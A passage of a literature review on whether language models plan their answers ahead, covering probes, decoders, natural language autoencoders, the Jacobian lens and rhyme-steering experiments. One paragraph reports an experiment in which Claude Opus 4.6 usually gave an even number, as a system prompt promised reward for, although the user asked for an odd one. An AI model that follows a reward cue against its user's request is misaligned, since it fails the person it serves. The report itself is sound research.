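Probes trained on counting tasks probably relied on the number in the prompt, which doesn't help on other tasks. Probes trained on natural language did better, so they picked up a signal less tied to one dataset. But they still failed in about a third of their tests, and GSM8K was especially difficult for probes trained on other data.

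Merzouk and colleagues tested whether the direction they had found could influence length by adding it to Llama's hidden states as the model answered GSM8K problems. At layer 24, subtracting it at a strength of 8 reduced the average answer from 227 tokens to 155, and adding it at the same strength increased the average to 283. Adding it at a strength of 12 raised the average to 741 tokens, and 58% of the answers reached the 1,024-token limit. The effect was less predictable at earlier layers. At layer 8, adding the direction at a moderate strength made answers shorter.

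The direction can therefore affect length, but this experiment can't show that the model normally uses it. The researchers steered at every token, with a direction from the second probe, so the result is only weak evidence about the model's state at the end of the prompt. They also chose the layer and the range of steering strengths after looking at the results, and they didn't try a random direction or check whether the steered answers were still correct. They avoid the word "plan" for these findings because they haven't shown that the model uses the estimate.

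Their results also leave out answers longer than 1,024 tokens, which might benefit most from being organised in advance. These made up fewer than 1% of Llama's answers on GSM8K but around a third on a dataset of long reasoning problems.

### A plan or a hard question?

Researchers can also try to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model writes the first word. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B and trained a probe on the hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict whether the first attempt would pass its tests. The probe reached an AUC of 0.881, which means it ranked a solved task above a failed one 88% of the time.

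Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, and more flexible predictors based on length did no better. Di Cicco then estimated how each entry of the hidden state varied with prompt length and subtracted that part. The probe's AUC fell only to 0.842, so it was not just detecting long prompts. Di Cicco also chose the layer without looking at the test data, because using that data to choose would have inflated the score.

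Length, however, captures little of the information in a task's wording. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco controlled for neither difficulty nor vocabulary. Difficulty alone could make success fairly predictable. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the model solves 70% of those and 10% of the hard ones. Its overall success rate would be 40%, about the same as Qwen's, and a predictor based only on whether a task is easy or hard would have an AUC of 0.81.

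One test would be to train a probe on a different model's states for the same tasks. If those states predicted Qwen's successes just as well, the original probe would be detecting task difficulty rather than anything about the program Qwen was going to write. Even if the probe passed this test, we would learn little about how Qwen organises its answer, because two correct programs can have different structures.

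Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applied much stricter controls to factual questions. The 784 questions came in three groups: well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Kazei compared each probe with the best of four predictors that had no access to hidden states. Each used one input: word frequencies, numerical features of the text, the subject area, or the question's group, which indicates its expected difficulty.

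With Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than the best of these baselines, which is within the variation between test runs. For obscure facts alone, it did slightly worse. With Llama 3.2 3B, on two other sets of questions, the probe beat the baselines by 21 to 25 points. So hidden states can considerably improve predictions of correctness, but this depends on the model, and a high probe score is hard to interpret without such baselines.

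Kazei's probes did better at predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer, beating the best baseline by 7.4 points with Qwen and 16.3 with Gemma 2 2B. This looks more like a choice about what the answer will do, but refusals tend to begin with stock phrases, so the probes may be predicting the opening word instead. Dong and colleagues tried to rule out that possibility in their tasks.

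Kazei could make Qwen start its answer like a refusal by pushing its hidden state in a suitable direction, but only about a third of these answers were refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state produced refusals at the same rate. For Qwen at least, this direction seems to control little beyond how the answer opens.

### Prepared for later or useful now

Even when a model has clearly computed some information, a text-only baseline can't show whether it did so to help with later text. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a hidden state might predict words beyond the next one. In pre-caching, the model computes information to help with later tokens even though it is useless for the next one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what the next token requires, and this happens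 to be useful later as well.

Pre-caching is possible because of how training works. Because later positions draw on earlier hidden states, an error at a later token also changes how the model computes those states. If ℓⱼ is the error at position j and θᵢ stands for the model's parameters as used at position i, the training signal is

signal = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms where j is greater than i reward the model for computing something at position i that is useful at the later position j. Wu and colleagues removed these terms to train what they call myopic models, which are not rewarded for this preparation. The performance gap between a myopic model and an ordinary one indicates how much pre-caching helps.

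In the first experiment, a model reads a series of random numbers and sometimes has to output a sum of the sines of the previous ten. This is much easier if it has computed each sine as the number arrived. Ordinary two-layer models learned to compute the sines in advance, with errors between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, hardly better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

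Preparation mattered far less with ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, and measured their average uncertainty about the next token. The last column expresses this as a number of equally likely options, as with the branching factor.

| Version of GPT-2 | Cross-entropy | Equally likely options |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 | 27 |
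| Myopic training | 3.40 | 30 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 | 206 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, though it had never learned to prepare anything for later. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what a model of this size carries forward. In the Pythia models, a second set they tested, the advantage of ordinary training over myopic training increased with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

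These results are now mainly of historical interest as evidence of what models do, because the largest model was small even for 2024 and the training texts were only 64 tokens long, too short for most answers that make several points. The distinction is still useful, though. If a story opens by a pond, the model needs to represent the pond to continue sensibly, and a probe could use that representation to predict a duck even if the model hasn't chosen the duck yet.

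But a breadcrumb can also be part of a latent template. A model that is about to write "Three things matter here" needs some representation of the three things to get the number right, and it can reuse it when it reaches each one. The distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs is about why the information is there, not whether the model later uses it, which may vary between models. Ma and Rui, for example, could read a coming rhyme from the internal states of three model families but found only one model, Gemma-3-27B, that relied on that information.

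### More than one continuation

How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and on route-finding problems. They chose not to use probes, because a probe's score depends partly on its own capacity and on how hard the target is to predict. They compressed groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes and counted how often different codes occurred together. From the counts they estimated mutual information:

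I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here A summarises the states for the whole prompt, and B summarises the state from which the model produces a particular later token. The sum is zero if A and B are independent.

In the grammar task, the prompt's states were most informative about the first token the model wrote. Their mutual information with the token ten places later was about a fifth as high. In the route-finding task, the model has to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal, using a list of connected pairs of points in the prompt. The information didn't fade steadily in this task. On short routes, with two points between start and goal, the prompt's states were more informative about the second point than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

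They also tested whether the states contain information about answers the model doesn't give. Each problem had two correct routes and a decoy that didn't lead to a solution, with no intermediate points in common. On short problems that the model solved, the prompt's states shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the decoy. On longer problems the ratio was 1.45, and the model solved only 60% of them. For models trained to predict several tokens at once, the ratio was 6.3 on short problems and 1.8 on longer ones.

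The decoy controls for the prompt's text, which lists the connections for all the routes. If mutual information is higher for the unused route than for the decoy, the model has done more than copy the list. But mutual information can't show whether the model makes any use of that route, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct measure of planning. They also ran these two tests only on the artificial tasks, and finding a route requires looking ahead in a way that describing oneself doesn't.

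If chat models behave similarly, their internal states at the end of the prompt may contain several candidate answers. A model asked for a metaphor about time could represent both a river and a thief before it writes, and a random draw could then decide between them. Probes trained to predict a single label would seem to fail in some of these cases, even though the model had represented both answers. Dong and colleagues propose using distributions as labels for sampled answers, which would suit such cases better.

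### The order of points

None of the properties in these experiments determines the order in which an answer makes its points. A model's description of what it is, what it can do and where it goes wrong could cover those points in reverse order with the same number of tokens. A step count gives the number of parts but not what they contain. The probe's label for the animal in a story records a single piece of content, but not where it appears or what surrounds it.

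Combining such probes wouldn't show whether the model has planned the order of its points. Suppose researchers could predict perfectly which five points an answer will make. Those points can come in 120 orders, and the probes' labels would be the same for every order. The model might have settled on the five points but still choose which to make next only as it writes.

A forum post, *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review*, distinguishes a vague theme, a topic and an outline of sections, all of which people call plans. The length of an answer and the animal in it are closer to a vague theme than to an outline. *ParaScopes* (2025) tried to recover a whole outline, including its order, from the model's internal state at the start of the answer, but found little sign of one in a model with 3 billion parameters.

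A probe for order would need questions where the order of the answer varies but the prompt doesn't dictate it. Researchers could ask about the benefits and risks of hundreds of different things, changing which of the two words comes first in the request. They would sample several answers to each prompt and record how often the risks came first. The topic would still partly predict the order, since an answer about smoking probably starts with the risks and one about exercise with the benefits. The probe would therefore have to beat a predictor that takes the topic into account, and preferably also a probe trained on another model's states for the same prompts.

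## Translating internal states into words

To train a probe, researchers must choose in advance which property to look for. Some newer methods avoid this choice by turning hidden states into text that researchers can read. *ParaScopes* credits *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) with pioneering the use of hidden states to predict later tokens. The methods that followed try to produce whole paragraphs or descriptions.

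Free text could in principle express several points in order, but it is harder to trust because a system that writes fluently can fill gaps with plausible guesses.

### Recovering the next paragraph

*ParaScopes* tests whether two decoders can recover a paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's hidden states at the break before it, before the model starts writing it. The paragraphs come from up to a million texts that the model wrote from prompts giving a title, a few topics and a length.

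The continuation decoder needs no training. It copies the saved states from every layer into a second run of the model, whose only input is a paragraph break. The model then writes up to 128 tokens, and anything in them about the original subject must come from the copied states.

The autoencoder decoder uses SONAR, a separate system that compresses text into 1,024 numbers and converts them back into text. The researchers trained a linear map to predict the next paragraph's SONAR numbers from the internal states at the paragraph break. SONAR then converted the predicted numbers into words.

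The table compares the results with the paragraph that the model really wrote. A language model judged subject and detail.

| How the text was produced | Embedding similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given a blank context | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Model given the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
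| Autoencoder decoder | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Model given the whole preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The autoencoder decoder usually gets the general subject right but almost none of the supporting facts. The continuation decoder misses the subject more often, but recovers more detail when it gets the subject right. In one example, the real paragraph was about understanding migraine triggers. The autoencoder decoder produced repetitive advice on understanding migraine disorders, and the continuation decoder wrote about sleep.

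None of these comparisons is a text-only baseline, and the title and topics in the prompt could often have been enough to name a related subject. The version that received five tokens of the real paragraph had no access to the prompt, so its results are fairly easy to match.

The researchers also applied the continuation decoder to Gemma-2-9B at each token near a paragraph break, using 20 pairs of topics, to see when the next topic appears in its internal states. The decoded text's similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that Gemma mostly prepares a paragraph when it reaches it.

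This decoder isn't well suited to finding a plan the model holds in the background, though. It continues the text from wherever the researchers took the state, so given a state from the middle of a sentence, it will mostly finish that sentence. The model could have represented the next topic even if the decoder doesn't write about it.

When the researchers inserted a paragraph break five tokens too early, the similarity to the second paragraph at that position was 0.45. This suggests that the break can prompt the model to work out what comes next, although the researchers caution that it doesn't do so in general. A model that works this way could follow the same sequence of topics every time without representing the whole sequence at once.

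### Explanations that can be turned back into states

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system trained to describe hidden states in ordinary prose. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a hidden state in place of one word of its prompt and writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the original state from the explanation alone.

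The two are trained together to minimise the reconstruction error:

loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

Here h is the hidden state, scaled to length 1, z is the explanation that the verbaliser wrote for it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

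FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − average state|²)

Always guessing the average state gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of the error from always guessing the average.

This objective doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable, since the two models could learn a private code. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in what the words mean.

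The explanations still contain many false statements, which the researchers call confabulations. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about names or quotations. Statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even though reconstruction improved.

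These checks cover only statements about text that the model has already read. If an explanation names the points that an answer will make, a researcher can compare it with the finished answer, but a match might come from the verbaliser's own knowledge. For example, if a hidden state represents nothing more specific than advice on buying a used car, the verbaliser could add price, inspection and paperwork by itself and often be right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could in principle infer more than the state contains.

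### Words that a state makes more likely

The Jacobian lens is cheaper to use and leaves less room for invention, because it produces a ranked list of single tokens instead of prose. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find the words that a hidden state disposes a model to write, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they compute

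J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The fraction describes how a tiny change to the state at layer ℓ and position t would change the final-layer state at position t′. The average covers all positions in 1,000 passages of text, and t′ includes the current position and every later one in the passage. To read a particular state h, they calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ · h))

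where norm rescales the result, W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final states into scores for tokens, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many passages is important because a state can have unusual effects in one particular text. What remains is its general tendency to make the model write each word.

Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the prompt was to count to five and introspect deeply, but the model's answer only counted to five. In the middle layers, words such as "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness" ranked near the top of the readout. The readout also contained "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it switched to the token the model was about to write.

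The prompt included a request for introspection, so the words about introspection aren't evidence of an unwritten self-description. In a related test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared at the top of the readout. Merely mentioning a concept could have almost as strong an effect as telling the model to think about it. "Halfway" is more relevant to answer templates, since a model that follows an outline needs some record of how far it has got, but in this case the prompt had set the sequence.

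Such representations affect how models describe themselves. Gurnee and colleagues asked three Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness, then removed the ten strongest lens directions from the hidden states in a band of middle layers. The descriptions remained fluent but became much more detached and mechanical, while other disturbances of the same size had little effect. The same happened when the models described another person's experience. The removed directions therefore seem to support a general way of writing about experience, much like the register in the therapy interviews, rather than a stored account of the model itself.

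The J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the part of a hidden state that a few of these lens directions can express. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the states, so most of what a model computes lies outside it, including some computation that clearly affects formatting. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the lens directions that represent numbers in the forties with those that represent numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

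A layout habit could likewise operate without producing anything the lens can detect. If training has made bullets or a familiar opening automatic, their absence from the readout would not mean that the model uses them at random.

### Two planned rhymes

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the end of the second line restricts the words before it. Both teams used them and altered the hidden states to see whether the representation they had found affected the text.

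Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an example from an earlier study of rhyme planning in Claude Haiku 3.5. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model usually ends the second with "rabbit". They applied the verbaliser at the line break, before the model had written the second line. The resulting explanation included several possible endings and repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also included quoted lines of verse that weren't in the prompt, so the repeated mention of a rabbit is more credible than the details around it.

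They then edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into states, and the difference between them gave a steering direction:

d = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

new h = h + α|h| · d / |d|

The strength α sets the size of the change relative to the original state. The researchers changed the state only at the line break. At strengths of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd or incoherent.

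The state at the line break therefore influences a word that comes several tokens later. But neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the edit did not replace one working rhyme with another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that it may only have made the model more likely to mention words from the edited explanation. When they replaced the whole state with one reconstructed from the edited explanation, Opus 4.6 showed no effect, but Haiku 3.5 consistently produced "mouse" when they used the layer where the earlier study had located the planning.

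Another of their experiments addresses the objection about word choice more directly. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers edited an explanation so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, then used the edit to steer the model at a single token of the prompt. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit contained no odd number for the model to repeat. But the behaviour was brittle and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

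Gurnee and colleagues used the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens readout for Sonnet 4.5 included "fight", and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight". They then swapped how strongly the hidden states pointed in the directions for "fight" and "light", leaving the rest of each state unchanged. With this change, the model ended the line in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

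This result is closer to Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning. The swap changed the rhyme and also the word before it, and the new phrase makes sense and rhymes with "night". But the researchers made the swap at every token position, so the result doesn't show that the state at the start of the line alone controlled the ending. The swap also changed only two adjacent words.

In a larger comparison, the lens also gave useful readings of planned rhymes more often than two older methods. One of those, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's next-token output from each layer, and it recovered almost no rhymes. At the end of a line of verse, the next token carries little information about the rhyme, so a method trained to find that token is likely to miss a rhyme planned for later.

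### What appears before the reply

The rhyme findings are about the end of a line that the model has just begun. Both methods have also found information relevant to a reply earlier, sometimes while the model is still processing the user's message.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They counted how often each explanation mentioned a language. Mentions of the reply's language appeared well before the model began writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

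In the Russian case, one possible cue was the word "vodka" in the user's message. But the explanations mentioned Russian before that word, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. Those examples probably trained the model to detect signs of a user's supposed first language.

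These explanations seem to describe a belief about the user as much as a decision about the reply. The model might represent the user as Russian and choose the language only when it starts to write. The researchers selected conversations in which the language had switched, so the five cases don't show how often the same representation occurs without a switch. Still, nobody had prompted the verbaliser to mention languages, so its repeated references to them are more convincing than answers to a leading question.

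Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained model with its base version on messages that called for a particular reaction. In one pair, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one, and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is" in that remark, the post-trained model's readout included "safe" for the smaller dose and "dangerous" for the larger one. The base model's readout contained words such as "pain" and "now" for both doses.

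The researchers found a similar difference with nine messages that mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked high in both models while they wrote their replies. In the post-trained model, these words also tended to rank near the top while it read the message. They report the same pattern when a user asks the model to think of an answer to a question.

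Post-training appears to make some of the assistant's reaction happen earlier. That reaction could influence what the reply says, for example by putting a warning about the overdose first. But the base model wrote similar condolences without such a strong early signal, so that kind of reply doesn't require early preparation. The words may also be a judgement of the message, which the model makes before deciding what to write or where to put it and draws on later.

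Anthropic employees did most of the work on both methods, mainly on Claude models, whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect. Both teams have published code and versions for open models, which other researchers can test. Chalnev independently developed a similar pairing of a verbaliser and a reconstructor.

### Looking for a whole outline

For its outline test, *ParaScopes* used a larger Llama model to summarise each finished text in four or five numbered points, and encoded each summary with SONAR. The researchers then trained a linear map to predict these encodings from the 3-billion-parameter model's states at the newline after the prompt. A language model compared each decoded outline with the one from the finished text, scoring both the content and the order of the points.

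The decoded outlines were at least moderately similar in subject to the real ones in 54% of cases. Only 24% shared at least minimal detail with the real outline, and the researchers describe the results as weak apart from general subject matter. For an article about migrating waterfowl, the decoded outline ended with monitoring and conservation, as the real one did. But it left out the regional trends in the middle of the real outline, and its numbering ran 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 5. Conservation is a natural way to end an article about wild birds, so the matching last point isn't much evidence of a plan.

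The researchers take this as a sign that the model either doesn't plan a whole outline or doesn't store one in a form that a linear map can read. They favour the first explanation because the next topic appeared so late in the tests around paragraph breaks. But those tests used a different model and a decoder that could easily miss a plan in the background.

The decoder may also have been a poor choice for outlines. SONAR was designed to represent sentences, and a list of five points with subpoints is much longer. The researchers compared their results with outlines that another model wrote after reading the full text, which doesn't test whether SONAR can preserve an outline's order. A simple check would be to encode the real outlines and decode them again without using the language model's hidden states.

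A natural language autoencoder can describe an outline in words, but its explanations follow their own template. Before reinforcement training, both parts of the autoencoder learned from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in short paragraphs with bold headings, and the explanations kept this style. Claude was told to describe the four or five features most important for predicting the next text, with the last one describing the very end of the passage. The verbaliser's prompt also specifies four or five snippets. Five headed paragraphs in an explanation might therefore reflect the tool's design and not a plan in the model.

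Opus 4.5 wrote those summaries after being told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. One example in the instructions was a list introduced as having three items, with only two given so far. Opus 4.5 could infer from the text that a third was due, without seeing any hidden states. The verbaliser began its training by imitating such guesses about what should come next, so a reader can't assume that every description of a coming structure reflects something in the hidden state.

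Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that shuffling the points in an explanation caused only a small drop in FVE, so the order of the points gives the reconstructor little information about the hidden state. An explanation could still include an explicit prediction about order, such as that an answer will cover benefits before risks, but researchers would need to check that the hidden state contained this information.

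The Jacobian lens has a more basic limitation, which is that it outputs a ranking of separate tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two entries, which the reader has to connect. Gurnee and colleagues propose ways to extend the lens to longer phrases, but they also note that a set of active concepts doesn't show how the model relates them to one another. If "benefits" ranks above "risks", the model is more disposed to write "benefits", but it may still plan to discuss the risks first.

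The lens can show a sequence of calculations. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers, in the order the model computed them. This all happened at a single token position, whereas an outline would have to determine what the model writes at different positions in the answer.

Even a readout with all the right points could be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which of them appeared in the readout after each comma. When the words were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of those already read at any time. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The model was representing the category, which brought most of its members into the readout. Similarly,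 if someone asked about the benefits of exercise and the readout contained five of them, the model might have represented the general topic without selecting those five.

So far, none of these three methods has recovered an ordered outline. They have found subjects, planned words and early reactions, and the rhyme experiments provide some causal evidence for the planned words. The autoencoder's steering method could be used to test for order. A researcher could take an explanation from the end of a prompt that predicts benefits before risks, reverse the two in the explanation, and steer the model with the difference. If the answer then covered the same points in the opposite order, and rewording the explanation without changing the order did not have this effect, the hidden state would have to contain more than a topic.

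## Changing the internal state to see whether the planned words change

A probe at the line break of a couplet can predict the coming rhyme just because attention has moved information about the sound of the first line's last word to that position. The model may still attend directly to that word when it generates the rhyme.

Steering and patching can show which position the model uses information from. If weakening the information about the planned rhyme at the line break changes the rhyme the model writes, the model was using that information. Inserting a different rhyme is a weaker test of normal behaviour, because a model might respond to a word inserted at a position where it would never store one itself.

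### Two candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the couplet about the carrot. Haiku usually writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line. The researchers approximated Haiku with a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the MLPs. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, so they could trace which features contributed to a given word.

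Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, with cues about sound and meaning combining at the end of the line to produce "rabbit". According to the tracing, the end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for the two candidate words, and these later promoted the final word.

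The replacement model is only an approximation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, from a comparison that suits an animal to a description that suits a habit. So one representation influenced both the planned word and the words leading up to it, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning requires.

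To find out where the influence came from, the researchers steered at one token at a time. They weakened the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. Steering changed the final word only when done at the line break. Weakening the first two features is uninformative at other tokens, because they weren't active there. But adding "green" at other tokens also had no effect, so the line break seems to have a special role for these features. The test didn't cover the features for the rhyming sound at the end of "grab it", and those features might matter just as much.

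Lindsey and colleagues then inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Neither word rhymed with most of the first lines, so the insertion overrode the rhyme. One line listed as a success ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal more than the exact word.

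This is strong evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan or their features missed some plans. More generally, they say their tracing gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes.

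### Improvisation on the same couplet

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Haiku's line. To decide whether the model had planned "habit", they looked for a feature, active before the model writes a given word, that meets two criteria:

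1. Future-token encoding: the feature promotes a word that the model will write later.
2. Precursor influence: suppressing the feature changes the next word and at least one word in between, and the later word disappears.

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation if a feature promotes the later word but has an effect only just before that word appears. No feature met both criteria for planning at any point in Gemma's line. The features behind "habit" responded either to sounds or to compulsion, as in "had to grab", and those that promoted the word itself had an effect only at the last step. Gemma apparently improvised, as Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to do.

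Failing to find a planning feature is weaker evidence than finding one. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) warns that a search starting from features that write a rhyming word can detect a plan only if it is visible through such features. The paper repeated the Haiku test on open models and also found no plan at the line break, where changing the state had no effect on the target rhyme for any of its pairs.

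Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. Their method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and was inconclusive for the other 36. In one planning case, the task was to form the largest number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" was active just before the first line of code, and the model's code began by sorting the list. When they suppressed this feature, the code began differently, never sorted the digits and failed the tests.

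Another of their examples is doubtful. The task was to find the n-th tetrahedral number, and the correct formula contains the factor (n + 2). Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" back to the first layer at the word "find". But "find" comes before "tetrahedral" in the prompt, and a model's state at a word depends only on the text up to that word, so the state at "find" can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature did make the model abandon the formula, so a feature can evidently meet the two criteria without being a plan.

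The base version of the model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often showed signs of planning on the tasks it failed, but for the wrong word. On the tetrahedral task it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign feature led it to the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. There were few tasks, though, and the planned ones may be harder.

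### Writing "an" because "accountant" comes next

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning over the shortest distance their definition allows. As in the "accountant" example, the model reads a description and has to write "a" or "an" before the noun. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions, 105 of which called for "an".

All five models were good at writing "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time. The 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14B model got more than 80% of them. In a similar task with "is" and "are", small models could do the subtraction but failed to use the result when choosing the verb one word earlier, so they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

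Inside the models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun that were active before the article. In the 14B model, the "accountant" features activated others that promote "an". The researchers then tested whether these features matter:

- Where a model had succeeded, they set its planning features to zero. The probability of a correct "an" fell.
- Where it had failed, they raised the features to five times their normal level. The probability of a correct "an" rose sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models.
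- Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write by default.
- Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a feature for "accountant" promotes "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. When they boosted the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through intermediate features for choosing an article. They also argue that the model treating "an accountant" as a single unit is unlikely to explain the result, because the same thing happens with "is 1 dog", which is much less plausible as a unit.

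The 4B and 8B models seem to have an incomplete version of the same mechanism. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". But the mechanism isn't general. On a Spanish version of the task with "el" and "la", the models had few planning features, and changing them made little difference.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme, and about 80% if a shared vowel was enough. The tracing showed that the larger models produce rhymes quite differently from Haiku. They start the second line with little preparation. When the line is about to end, features that signal this make the models attend back to the end of the first line, retrieve the rhyming sound and choose a word that fits.

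To test for planning, the researchers weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from a couplet with a different sound. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of only about 60%. This is good evidence of forward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, since a representation at the end of the first line controls the sound of a word several tokens later.

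The words in between changed too, but backward planning also requires the new words to make the new rhyme more fitting. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines and asked the model to supply one while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines, so the altered lines apparently didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the originals.

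The researchers also found some planning on a smaller scale, within phrases of a few words. In a minority of couplets, the 14B model had an active feature for a specific word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers added features like this while the models continued children's stories, the models often wrote the word. The larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit it, such as "had a recurring dream". Few outputs met all three criteria of containing the word, staying coherent and adapting the context.

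### From the last word to the line break

Ma and Rui compared the information probes can read from models with the information the models use. They trained probes on couplets from Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, in which the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break did much better than a guess based on word frequencies, while a probe looking eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than such a guess.

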